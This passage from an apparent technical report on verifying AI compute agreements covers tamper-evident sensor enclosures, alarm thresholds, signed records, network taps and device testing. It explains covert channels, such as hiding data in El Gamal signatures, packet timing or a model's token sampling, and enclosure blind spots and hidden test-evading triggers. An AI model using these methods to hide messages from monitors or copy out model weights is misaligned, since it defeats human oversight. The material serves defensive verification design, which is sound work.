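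Repairs reduce this margin. After the team drilled a 5-millimetre hole and repaired the electrodes, only 18 values were still wrong. Correcting them would take a search of about 62 bits, which the same hall could finish in under two hours. After a repaired 0.3-millimetre hole, only eight were wrong. The team had made these attacks easier than they would be in practice, and a separate measurement of each capacitor's full value still revealed both holes. But that measurement only triggers an alarm, which an attacker inside the device might be able to disable, so it gives weaker protection than destroying the key. The team suggests materials that are harder to repair and a mesh layout that varies, neither of which the prototype had.

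Once the device has derived its key at start-up, damage to the cover no longer protects that key. The key and the decrypted data are then in working memory and on internal wires, where a probe might read them. The circuit therefore keeps measuring the cover, compares each value with its start-up value and the previous reading, and erases the secrets if either difference is too large. One pass over the whole cover takes about 40 milliseconds, or 0.4 seconds if the circuit averages ten readings to reduce noise. The device also needs enough stored charge to finish erasing if someone cuts the power.

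*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises another objection to using PUFs to disable AI chips. Losing the key disables a chip only if the chip needs data that the key unlocks, such as its firmware, to run. One leaked copy of that firmware could get every damaged chip running again. A power sensor doesn't have this problem, because its signing key is unique and a copy of its firmware wouldn't help anyone forge its readings.

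A battery-free cover would suit a rack sensor well, because racks lose power for ordinary reasons and an intact sensor would restart when power returns. If the cover ages so much that the device can no longer recover the key, someone can measure the cover again and set a new key. The verifier has to control that procedure, or the prover could use it to register a cover that already has a hole in it.

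### Radio waves inside the case

Lining a whole server with mesh is difficult and expensive. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2022) protects one with two antennas instead. One antenna transmits over a range of frequencies, and the other records how strongly each frequency arrives. The waves reflect off the metal case and everything in it, and the reflections interfere with one another, so the recorded strengths form a fingerprint of the interior. The system records a reference while the case is intact, then keeps measuring and raises an alarm if a measurement differs from the reference by more than a threshold.

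To test it, the team had a robot push metal needles through ready-made holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick once they were at least 16 millimetres deep. Detection was harder in a running server because its fans moved and its temperature changed. There, over ten days, the system reliably detected needles 1 millimetre thick and 40 millimetres deep.

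Radio sensing can protect existing equipment, and the owner can open the case for a repair and record a new reference afterwards. However, it needs uninterrupted power and may not detect changes in some parts of a crowded case. It also seems poorly suited to a rack sensor only 10 centimetres across, since the radio waves are 3 to 14 centimetres long. It would be better suited to the sheet-metal enclosures that MIRI proposes around groups of eight racks, although the jammers inside them would drown out the signal unless the system took its measurements during pauses in the jamming.

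The original system used 7 GHz of radio spectrum, which regulators might not allow. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 MHz would be enough. They inserted a 0.3-millimetre needle 20 millimetres deep into a desktop computer at 250 positions. The system detected every insertion with the full 7 GHz but missed 77 per cent of them with 20 MHz, even at a favourable frequency.

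The remedy was a reconfigurable surface, a panel of 64 small, individually switchable reflectors. Each reflector either reflects a wave unchanged or inverts it, so changing the settings changes how waves travel through the case. Some settings make the reflections almost cancel at the receiver, so that a small disturbance shows up clearly. Other settings reduce the effect of a moving fan. The results below are for a 20 MHz band at another frequency.

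| Panel settings | Fan and threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Random | Fan on, threshold raised | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned with the fan running | Fan on, threshold set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned with the fan running | Fan on, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, the system either raised constant false alarms or missed most of the needles. Tuning removed most of the fan's effect. The surface also helps against an attacker who transmits a signal to cancel the intrusion's effect. If the system keeps changing the settings in secret, the attacker doesn't know what to cancel. At the best frequencies, this attack hid fewer than 10 per cent of the needles.

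The enclosure misses one needle in five, and the misses aren't random, because some positions in the case are less sensitive than others. A prover who had rehearsed on a replica might know where these blind spots are, so the miss rate might be too high even for a verifier who relies on deterrence. Switching between several panel settings could move the blind spots, though each setting would need its own reference.

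#### A room as the sensor

With all these devices, the verifier has to trust electronics that the prover hosts. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*. They wanted to confirm remotely that nobody had moved nuclear warheads out of a store, and they demonstrated the method in a steel shipping container filled with empty drums.

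The container held two antennas and 20 aluminium mirrors on motors. Each mirror could turn to 200 positions, and each combination of positions produced a different radio fingerprint. The verifier visits once, records the fingerprints for a random selection of combinations, and keeps both secret. After the room is sealed, the verifier occasionally sends one of these combinations, and the prover has to set the mirrors to it and promptly return the fingerprint. If the room has changed, the fingerprint won't match the recorded one. The verifier uses each combination only once and can mix in random combinations whose fingerprints it never recorded, because the prover can't tell which ones they are.

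Moving a drum by about a millimetre changed the fingerprint measurably, and the system was stable enough over four weeks for the verifier to recognise correct answers. Each measurement takes about 0.4 seconds, so the verifier could record a year of hourly challenges in an hour on site. The prover can't list all the answers in advance, because 20 mirrors give at least 10¹⁸ distinguishable combinations.

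A prover could instead measure the intact room many times and train a neural network to predict the answers. Tobisch and colleagues tried this with up to 1.28 million measurements, but could not predict the answers accurately enough with all 20 mirrors in use. They extrapolated that about 11 million measurements would suffice, which would take about eight weeks to collect. That is less than the 13 weeks between quarterly inspections, so a real system would need more mirrors, including a generous margin for improvements in machine learning.

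The paper mentions data centres as a possible use. A working data hall changes far too much for this method, because fans run and technicians move about. The method would suit a locked store of AI chips that a country had agreed to take out of service.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these enclosures gives a slightly different reading each time, even when nobody touches it. A low alarm threshold catches smaller intrusions but raises more false alarms. Engineers express the threshold in multiples of the standard deviation, or sigma, which measures the typical size of this noise.

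If the hall's 1,000 sensors each check their enclosure once a minute, they make about 526 million checks a year. If the noise were Gaussian and only deviations in one direction counted, a five-sigma threshold would give about 150 false alarms a year, and a six-sigma threshold about one every two years. But checking once a minute may be too slow to protect a key, and checking ten times a second gives noise 600 times as many chances to cross the threshold.

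| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms a year, one check a minute | False alarms a year, ten checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 | 17,000 | 10 million |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | 150 | 90,000 |
| 6 sigma | 1 in 1 billion | 0.5 | 310 |
| 7 sigma | 1 in 780 billion | 0.0007 | 0.4 |

One way to lower the threshold safely is to require two high readings in a row. If the errors are independent, two consecutive false readings at four sigma are about as rare as a single one at six sigma.

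Real errors often aren't independent, usually because of temperature. If the hall warms up and every reading drifts upwards by one sigma, a six-sigma threshold behaves like a five-sigma one, and false alarms become about 290 times as frequent. Requiring two readings in a row to cross the threshold then offers little protection, because both contain the same drift. A cooling failure would affect all 1,000 sensors at once. Anderson considers temperature the worst cause of false alarms in security modules, ahead of vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference.

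Even after compensation, the battery-free cover's readings drifted by up to 3.3 sigma between −20 and +60 °C. To allow for this drift, Immler and colleagues had to make the digitising steps twice as wide, which reduced the information in each value from 5.2 bits to 4.2 and made small changes harder to detect.

Vibration can cause false alarms that the Gaussian calculation doesn't predict. A technician who slides a heavy server into the next rack delivers a jolt unrelated to the everyday noise. If each sensor received one jolt a year strong enough to cross the threshold, the verifier would face 1,000 false alarms a year. The prover also controls the hall's temperature and much of its vibration, so it could cause false alarms deliberately until the verifier agreed to a higher threshold.

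Short tests can't settle whether a design is good enough. The tuned radio system's false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent would mean 24 false alarms a minute across 1,000 enclosures checked once a minute. Its zero per cent rate came from setting the threshold at the highest of 250 undisturbed readings. That guarantees no false alarms among those readings, but it is little evidence that the system would meet a target of one in a billion. A manufacturer could collect a billion readings by running 1,000 units for two years at one check a minute, or for about a day at ten checks a second. The faster test would miss the effects of changing seasons, worn fans and ageing parts, which cause much of the trouble.

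### Heat, cables and repairs

A rack sensor is easy to keep cool. Assuming its electronics use 5 watts, a sealed box of 10 by 10 by 20 centimetres would run only about 5 °C warmer than the still air around it. The measuring circuit for the battery-free cover uses 0.6 of those 5 watts.

The power cable doesn't have to enter the sealed space. If the transducer is a ring around the cable, the enclosure can be a ring too, with mesh lining the hole and covering the outside. The mesh's metal shield would need an insulating gap, since a complete metal shell around the transducer would carry currents that weaken the field it measures. The sensor's own supply and data wires still have to go through the wall, and filters on the supply can stop it from carrying signals that reveal the key. An optical fibre for the data would need a hole only about a quarter of a millimetre wide. Immler and colleagues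 tested their covers with a laboratory power supply, so a designer should repeat the measurements beside a cable carrying 170 amperes.

AI chips are much harder to enclose because they produce far more heat: one NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, 240 times as much as the assumed sensor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design for flexHEG, a secure processor that checks what an AI chip does, with an enclosure protecting both. It explores several ways to let the heat out. The enclosure wall could run between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. With air cooling, the air could pass through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, while radio waves detect any change in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier, or the liquid inside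 could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no coolant crosses the boundary.

The size of the enclosure is another compromise. Engineers could develop an enclosure for a whole rack sooner, because it can use standard dimensions and they would need to know little about the chips inside. But a single breach would give access to every chip, and someone would have to open the enclosure more often for repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips would cause an interruption about every 26 days. Many of these would not need a technician, but opening a sealed rack even a few times a year would give the prover regular opportunities to tamper. Spare chips inside the enclosure could replace failed ones and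 delay the need to open it.

If the response to tampering must disable an AI chip as well as erase its keys, the flexHEG design could destroy the chip, for example with a surge from charged capacitors or with permanent electrical links built into it. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, proposed fitting valuable chips with a tamper sensor and a destructive mechanism at the factory. False alarms would then be very expensive. At $4 million per rack, each chip costs about $55,000, so 150 false alarms a year would destroy more than $8 million worth of chips even if each alarm destroyed only one.

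Companies have begun to develop these enclosures. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says that those made by one company, TamperSec, prevent nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. An enclosure could do this by keeping people away from the chip, without sensing changes that small, because anyone making them needs direct access to it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, and aims for a design that data centres could use within one to three years. That estimate is for an enclosure that leaves evidence of tampering, and the report treats one that could withstand an openly hostile state as a separate project, which governments with access to classified research may be better placed to judge.

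## Protecting the firmware and authenticating the readings

An enclosure can keep the signing key secret, but the readings still have to leave the sensor over cables that the prover owns. The prover will also want to inspect the readings, in case the sensor is sending the verifier more than it should. The verifier therefore needs data that the prover can read but can't forge.

Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia for a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes the plan, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would each install seismometers on the other's territory to detect underground explosions. The host might suspect that the instruments were also sending spying data, and the country that installed them might suspect the host of replacing real signals with fake ones.

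### Why the two sides can't share a key

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) first describes an authentication method that armed forces commonly used. The sender adds some expected bits to the message and encrypts both with a key that the receiver also has. If the sender adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit measurement, someone without the key can only guess a 64-bit block, and each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to a message that ends in 16 zeros.

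The method fails if the prover has to read the message, because the key that decrypts it can also encrypt a forgery. One workaround was to give the prover each key just after the message had gone out. The prover then couldn't forge that message, but it could only check the message for hidden content after it had left.

Public-key signatures remove this conflict, because the public key can check a signature but can't make one. The prover can examine every message before passing it on but can't forge one. This is even more useful in a treaty with many members, where a shared key would let any state that could check the data also forge it. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia paper, recommended authentication at all critical monitoring stations, with public keys for treaties of this kind. In *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide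 Stations* (1999), engineers signed a station's messages, authenticated the commands sent to it, and changed its keys by remote command.

If the verifier built the sensor, it may have kept a copy of the private key, which it could use to fabricate evidence of a violation. A guilty prover could also claim that genuine evidence was fabricated. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) solves this by chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. All the parties would then have to collude to forge a record. In a rack sensor, each side could supply its own signing module, and a reading would count only if it carried both signatures.

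### How a signature can hide a message

Signatures also gave instruments a new way to leak information. In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that the Soviet Union would have needed signed messages that the United States could not forge. Simmons realised that the signatures themselves could carry hidden information, and that ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

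The leak is possible because many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one message has many valid signatures. A malicious sensor can encode information in its choice of signature, and anyone who knows the encoding can read it.

One of the schemes that Simmons analysed, by El Gamal, works as follows. The public values are a prime number *p*, a number *w*, and the public key *k* = *w*^*u* mod *p*, where *u* is the private key and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. To sign a message *m*, the sensor picks a random number *r*, computes

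*x* = *w*^*r* mod *p*,

and solves *m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1) for *y*. The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check it by confirming that *w*^*m* = *k*^*x* × *x*^*y* (mod *p*). To hide a message, the sensor uses it in place of the random number *r*. A receiver who knows *u* recovers it as

*r* = (*m* − *ux*) ÷ *y* (mod *p* − 1).

If *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 6, then *k* = 8. To sign the reading 9 and hide the number 3, the sensor computes the signature (10, 5). The prover's check gives 11 on both sides, so the signature is valid. The receiver recovers the hidden number by computing (9 − 60) ÷ 5 (mod 22), which is 3. With numbers of realistic size, the prover can't tell a hidden message from an ordinary random number.

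A modern 64-byte signature of this type could hide up to 32 bytes. If each rack sensor sent one signed 16-bit reading a minute, the signature could hide 16 more readings, so the verifier could get a reading about every four seconds instead of the one a minute that the prover agreed to.

This version of the trick requires the verifier to know the private key. A compromised sensor that generates its own key and never reveals it can still leak a few bits per signature by choosing which of several valid signatures to send. A scheme that permits only one valid signature per message, such as RSA with fixed padding, closes the channel. Its signatures are 256 bytes for a 2,048-bit key, which is four times as long.

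### Building an authenticated record

The prover can delete a signed message, delay it, or resend an old one without forging anything. To expose all three, a rack sensor that takes 1,000 power samples a second could build its records in the following way.

1. **Sample and hash.** The sensor collects one second of samples and computes their hash. If anyone later alters a sample, the hash will no longer match.
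2. **Count.** It gives the record the next number in sequence. A repeated number exposes a replay, and a missing number exposes a deletion.
3. **Add the time.** A record that arrives long after its stated time exposes a delay.
4. **Chain.** The sensor includes the hash of the previous record, so each record also fixes everything before it. Someone who steals the key next year could sign a new version of today's record, but it would not fit the chain that the verifier already holds.
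5. **Sign.** The signature covers all of these parts, so changing any of them makes it invalid.
6. **Report regularly that all is well.** Deleting the newest records leaves no gap in the numbering. If the sensor has to send a signed message every minute even when nothing has happened, silence exposes the deletion.

Nuclear inspectors use most of these elements. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), the IAEA in 1998 required electronic seals to have memory for 1,000 time-stamped events with unique serial numbers, and preferred that they use public-key cryptography. Sandia's Remotely Monitored Sealing Array is a battery-powered fibre seal that sends tamper alarms and health reports by radio.

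The record protects data only after the sensor signs it. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, describe a system with long cables between its sensors and the electronics that digitized their signals. The facility was built without tamper-indicating conduit for these cables, so workers later had to install several hundred metres of it, with sealed junction boxes, and inspectors had to keep checking it all. Placing the electronics next to the sensors would have avoided most of this work.

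Even a perfect record shows only which key signed it, not what the transducer measured. Simmons's 1988 paper calls its result a complete technical solution, but it assumes that the measuring system is sound and that cheats can only manipulate the data.

### Protecting the program

A sensor's firmware is the program stored inside it. If someone changes the firmware so that it lowers each reading before signing it, the record will still pass every check above. Omura explains the usual remedy, which is to treat the program as a message that its maker signs. The machine then checks the signature before running the program. This assumes that the machine has a protected module to check the signature, and that nobody can bypass it.

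In a sensor, the module could be a small program in permanent memory that runs first at every start. It would load the firmware only if both the prover and the verifier had signed it, so neither side could change it alone. Cankaya considers this check simple enough for minimal hardware. The module should also refuse versions older than the current one, because an old version can have valid signatures and a known flaw. These checks cover only what the sensor loads at start-up and would miss an attack on the running program, which is a reason to restart the sensor regularly.

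A cautious update procedure is slow, and the flaw it is meant to fix stays open until the update is installed. Tolk and colleagues report that when the IAEA and an operator share equipment, the agency has to approve any software change the operator proposes, and agency staff will probably install it. A complex change may need a new vulnerability review, in which reviewers assume that the attacker runs the facility and has the state's support.

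A sensor with less software needs fewer updates. Fixed-function logic is circuitry built for one task, with no program to replace. Cankaya wants network taps to use it because it gives a remote attacker almost nothing to exploit. It would suit a rack sensor that only samples, counts, hashes and signs, but a mistake in the circuit could mean replacing all 1,001 sensors in the example hall.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, are a compromise. Cankaya and colleagues favour them partly because an attacker at the chip factory can't know in advance what the circuit will be. But the configuration file needs the same protection as firmware.

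### Managing the keys

Coram, Hymel and colleagues, in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, trace four generations of Sandia's electronic seals. The first generation used shared keys because they need little computation, which lets a battery last for years, and because they work with simple electronics that are easier to inspect. But each seal needed one key for signing and another for encryption, so the example hall would need 2,002 keys. Staff also had to load both keys into each seal by hand, which meant that copies existed outside the seal.

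Each second-generation seal created its own signing keys and kept the private key inside. It then sent the public key over the operator's network. An operator that replaced this key with its own could have forged messages from the seal, although it would also have needed the seal's encryption key.

The third generation prevents this substitution. Before a seal leaves a secure location, such as the inspectorate's headquarters, a device that the inspectors control signs the seal's public key. The inspectors' computer can then recognise every genuine seal using only that device's public key. In the fourth generation, the seal and the computer also establish new encryption keys over the network, then discard the temporary keys used to create them. Someone who later extracts the seal's permanent key therefore can't decrypt old messages.

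When one of these seals detects tampering, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key. Inspectors can recognise the default key, so they see a sign of tampering instead of an unexplained loss of data. A rack sensor could do the same, or it could derive its key from its enclosure, as the battery-free cover does.

Keys inside ordinary processors have less physical protection. Many processors can perform attestation, which *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes as proving to outsiders that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. Research published in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from its processors, and the prover has that access.

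### Keeping trustworthy time

A running count shows the order of the records but not when the sensor made them. If the sensor has a live link, the verifier can note when each record arrives, which gives the latest time the sensor could have made it. To find the earliest time, the verifier can send an unpredictable number and require the sensor to include it in the next record, since nobody could have prepared that record before the number existed.

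A sensor that inspectors read only on site has to rely on its own clock. A typical quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, or about two and a half minutes between quarterly inspections. That hardly matters for a power meter, and the inspector can measure the drift at each visit. A drift of hours needs an explanation. The prover controls the building's network, so the sensor can't rely on it to correct the drift.

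### Copying the operator's own instruments

Sometimes the host already has a suitable instrument, and the inspectors only need a trustworthy copy of its data. Sandia and the European Commission developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) for this purpose. It is a junction box on the cable between an instrument and the operator's computer. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues) describes how the box copies the signal bit by bit without affecting the original, even if the box loses power. According to Hymel and Thomas (2016), a custom circuit board handles the copying and cryptography, and an ordinary single-board computer packages the data and sends them on.

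*Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, sets out what each side required. The operator wanted a box that could never disturb its signal, whether through normal use, a fault or deliberate misuse by an inspector. The box also had to meet the operator's instrument standards, and the operator had to be able to bypass it at any time. The inspectors wanted a copy of the data that was complete, byte-for-byte identical, protected against tampering and eavesdropping, and interpretable. Each packet of copied data therefore carries the time, the box's identity number, the direction of travel, a packet number and a signature.

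Because the operator has the right to bypass the box, the inspectors would need some other way to tell a bypassed box from an idle instrument.

Sandia tested the prototypes for several months with simulated data at up to 115,200 bits per second. It compared input and output byte by byte, with the box switched on, switched off and removed. The prototypes passed every test after the team fixed several software bugs. The box and the instrument use separate clocks, so in theory the box could occasionally misread a bit and turn a P in a barcode into a Q. The team never saw this happen.

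This problem arises because the requirements conflict. A box that must never interfere can only listen, so it cannot ask for data to be sent again after an error, as two communicating computers can. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the operator and the inspectors would have to negotiate a compromise. Misread data could cause more trouble in a system that compares hashes, because one misread bit changes the whole hash and may look like tampering.

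The next step was a field trial with Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, at the Springfields fuel factory in England. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* says the trial was meant to show whether the copied data were useful, find unforeseen problems and confirm that the operator could accept the method. One box copied data from a barcode scanner and another from a weighing terminal, at a gate where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride entered and left.

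Neither instrument showed which way a cylinder was going or how full it was. But when a cylinder with the same barcode came back at a different weight, inspectors could calculate how much material it had delivered or taken away. Over time they could estimate how much uranium the factory processed and which cylinders were inside. The operator might consider these estimates sensitive even if it didn't mind sharing the individual readings. The trial ended in November 2015, and Sandia then developed a version for commercial production.

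EDAS provides weaker evidence than a sensor that the verifier supplies. At Springfields, the box received a weight only when the factory's system requested one from the terminal, and it would have signed any weight it received, even a false one. Sandia National Laboratories (2014) still listed a tamper-indicating enclosure as something to consider for the future. In a data centre, a similar box could copy readings from the prover's own power meters as an inexpensive cross-check on the verifier's sensors, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

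### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Two 2026 designs led by Naci Cankaya use network taps that send the verifier only hashes of an AI cluster's traffic. An optical splitter lets the prover see what the taps send.

Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device sits at the boundary of the data centre. It hashes the traffic and also cleans it, because a prover could hide data in parts of the traffic that the hashes don't cover. Each packet has a header with delivery information, and some header fields can hold almost any value. The device overwrites these fields. Some must be unpredictable to stop outsiders from hijacking connections, so the device fills those with random numbers that neither side can choose alone. Each side's processor first commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The result is random if at least one side was honest.

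The timing of packets can carry a message too, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. If it releases them every 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, the prover could still send about 19 bits per interval, or 1,900 bits per second, by varying the number of packets, and far more by varying their order. Cankaya and colleagues propose fixing both the number and the order for each connection.

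The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. A model picks each token (a word or part of one) partly at random, and rounding differences between computers make its choices hard to reproduce exactly. The prover could therefore hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per chip per second could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Closing this leak requires replaying the computation exactly. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the prover records details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together.

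The taps in Cankaya's system for MIRI are meant to be as simple as possible. They hash groups of packets without interpreting the contents or detecting where one file ends and the next begins. The secure facility that checks the verifier's samples does the complicated analysis. For ordinary use of AI models, the taps could surround groups of only a few hundred chips. MIRI's design also needs header cleaning. In their earlier design, Cankaya and colleagues expected to do some of this in software at large sites, but MIRI's version requires fixed circuits, which nobody has yet built for this task.

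MIRI's taps send hashes without timestamps because the prover can't check the last digits of a timestamp. If a tap reported the time to the nearest nanosecond but the prover could check it only to the nearest microsecond, the tap could use the last three digits to leak about 10 bits per hash. Instead, the prover and the verifier each note the time when a hash arrives.

To check the hashes, the prover divides its own copy of the traffic into groups by the agreed rule and hashes each group. If a result differs from what the tap sent, either the tap has misbehaved or one of the copies contains an error. The traffic determines the correct hash, so the tap cannot hide a message in it. Before the hashes leave the building, equipment that the prover controls receives and retransmits them, which removes any signal hidden in the light or its timing. A second splitter lets the verifier's tap confirm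 that this equipment did not change the hashes.

A signature could bring back the hidden channel that Simmons found, unless the scheme permits only one valid signature per message. But without signatures, a prover could drop or replace hashes on the way to the verifier, so the verifier has to trust the link. Cankaya suggests that taps might sign a single value that summarises many hashes, but leaves open how much traffic each hash should cover.

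Hashing packets in very small groups would expose the prover's secrets. If each hash covered only one token, the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up the answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialised chip could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time would make such guessing infeasible. It would also reduce the storage needed for hashes, which would fill 200 million gigabytes a year for a cluster of 100,000 chips if each packet were hashed separately. The prover would have to store up to 1.26 billion gigabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

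### How much data a rack sensor would send

The same division of labour would suit a power sensor, which could give the raw samples to the prover and send the verifier only hashes, signatures and the agreed reading once a minute. As with a tap, the prover would recompute the hashes and later produce the samples for randomly chosen seconds inside a secure facility. The verifier could then have the detailed power trace analysed for signs of AI training without receiving it.

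At 4 bytes per sample, a sensor that takes 1,000 samples a second produces 346 MB a day. A 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature each second come to only 8.3 MB a day, and the count and the time would add about 1.4 MB. The prover would need about 126 terabytes to store a year of samples from all 1,001 sensors, which fits on five of the €500 hard drives in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate.

| What the sensor sends to the verifier | Per sensor per day | Whole hall per day |
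|---|---|---|
| Every sample | 346 MB | 346 GB |
| Hash and 64-byte signature each second | 8.3 MB | 8.3 GB |
| Hash and post-quantum signature each second | 212 MB | 212 GB |
| Hash each second, post-quantum signature each minute | 6.2 MB | 6.3 GB |

A large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key in RSA and other common signature schemes. A sensor that will serve for many years may therefore need a post-quantum scheme, which should resist such a computer. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2024, takes 2,420 bytes. Sending one every second would cancel most of the data savings from hashing.

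Because each record contains the previous record's hash, a single signature can cover a whole minute of records. The hashes and signatures then take less space than the ordinary signatures did at one per second, but the verifier has to wait up to a minute before it can rely on the newest hashes. ML-DSA also permits many valid signatures for the same message, so a dishonest sensor could still hide data in its choice of signature. Signing once a minute instead of once a second would give it a sixtieth as many chances to do so.

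## Checking a device that one side built and the other side hosts

Seals, enclosures and signatures protect a sensor from changes made after both sides have accepted it, but they don't protect against hidden functions it had from the start. The prover has to consider that a sensor the verifier built might record more from its power cable than it is supposed to. If the prover built the sensor, or had it alone for a week, the verifier has to consider that it might be designed to give falsely low readings when triggered. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes the same two risks in electronics that inspect nuclear warheads, where hidden functions could leak secrets to the inspectors or let a fake warhead pass inspection.

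The prover's check (certification) and the verifier's check (authentication) can also interfere with each other. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, point out that certification is a prime opportunity for the host to tamper, because it may involve taking the device apart. Under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors who brought their own radiation detectors had to send them 30 days ahead. The host could partly disassemble them during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and kept them in its own building between uses. The inspectors mainly checked that the detector still counted more neutrons near a test source. This was acceptable because the detectors only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A sensor that runs software and signs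 its readings needs a more thorough check.

### From joint design to installation

Each side wants to be the last to examine the device, because whoever had it last could have altered it. The two sides can solve this problem by working in the same room at the critical moments and making some choices at random. For the hall with 1,001 sensors, the sequence might run as follows.

1. **Agree on the design.** Both sides approve the circuit diagram, the parts list, the firmware's source code and the tests.
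2. **Build too many.** The factory makes perhaps 1,200 sensors.
3. **Record a baseline.** The verifier measures how each sensor responds to a secret series of test inputs.
4. **Dismantle some.** Each side picks sensors at random and takes them apart in its own laboratory.
5. **Certify the rest.** The prover examines the remaining sensors without damaging them, while the verifier's staff watch.
6. **Authenticate them again.** The verifier repeats its secret tests, while the prover's staff watch.
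7. **Create the keys and close the enclosures.** Each sensor generates its signing key only now, because the prover could have read an earlier key during its examination.
8. **Store and assign.** The sensors wait under both sides' seals. The parties draw lots for which sensor goes on which rack, so nobody can prepare one for a particular place.

An open design helps both sides, especially if it uses parts that anyone can buy. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing such designs and paying outsiders who find flaws, while each side keeps its test data secret. But a published design only shows what the device should contain, and doesn't prove that the device was built that way.

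Dismantling spare devices shows what is inside those devices, but not inside the ones left in use. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule under which the inspectors supply *n* copies of an instrument, the host destroys all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. The paper puts the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)], or one in 45 for ten copies, which is the chance that the two survivors are the only two altered copies. If one altered copy is enough to steal a secret, that copy has a two-in-ten chance of surviving. Dismantling also fails if every copy has the same flaw and it is too small for the laboratory to detect.

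Seals have the same weaknesses in storage as anywhere else. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host state can defeat most of them unnoticed, so the verifier shouldn't leave a device in the prover's warehouse for long after last testing it. A whole-surface enclosure like PNNL's would at least give the prover fewer ways into the device.

### Repeating a secret test

The baseline in step 3 comes from fuzzing, a software-testing method in which testers feed a program random inputs and see what goes wrong. Vavrek and colleagues applied it to a complete gamma-ray detector. They made 100 half-minute measurements of a weak caesium source, each with random settings, including a random time on the system's clock. After someone else has had the detector, the inspector replays the same settings and compares the results statistically, because radioactive decay is random and counts vary even under identical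 conditions.

The team then altered the software so that it added 10 per cent to the counts during the hour of a planned inspection. A host could use such a change to hide the removal of a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material. When the team replayed the series, 38 of the 100 measurements differed from the baseline by more than the alarm threshold, compared with none when the software was unaltered. A hash of the analysis program would not have detected the change, because it was in a separate library that the program used. A different alteration, which pushed the total count towards an expected value, set off the alarm in 70 of 100 measurements.

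In the latter experiment, however, the detector had probably drifted, and the team had to double the threshold. Even then, one measurement with unaltered software gave a false alarm. The team took both series of measurements in the same room within a few hours, whereas a treaty instrument would travel across the world between the first series and the second.

The more serious gap is that a test can miss a hidden function triggered only by conditions the test doesn't include. If the altered software responded only to plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, tests with caesium would never trigger it. A rack sensor could have a flaw that responds only to the once-a-second rhythm of AI training. The verifier should test the sensor with both steady currents and real power traces from training runs, and set its clock to dates throughout its planned service.

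### What inspecting the circuit board can show

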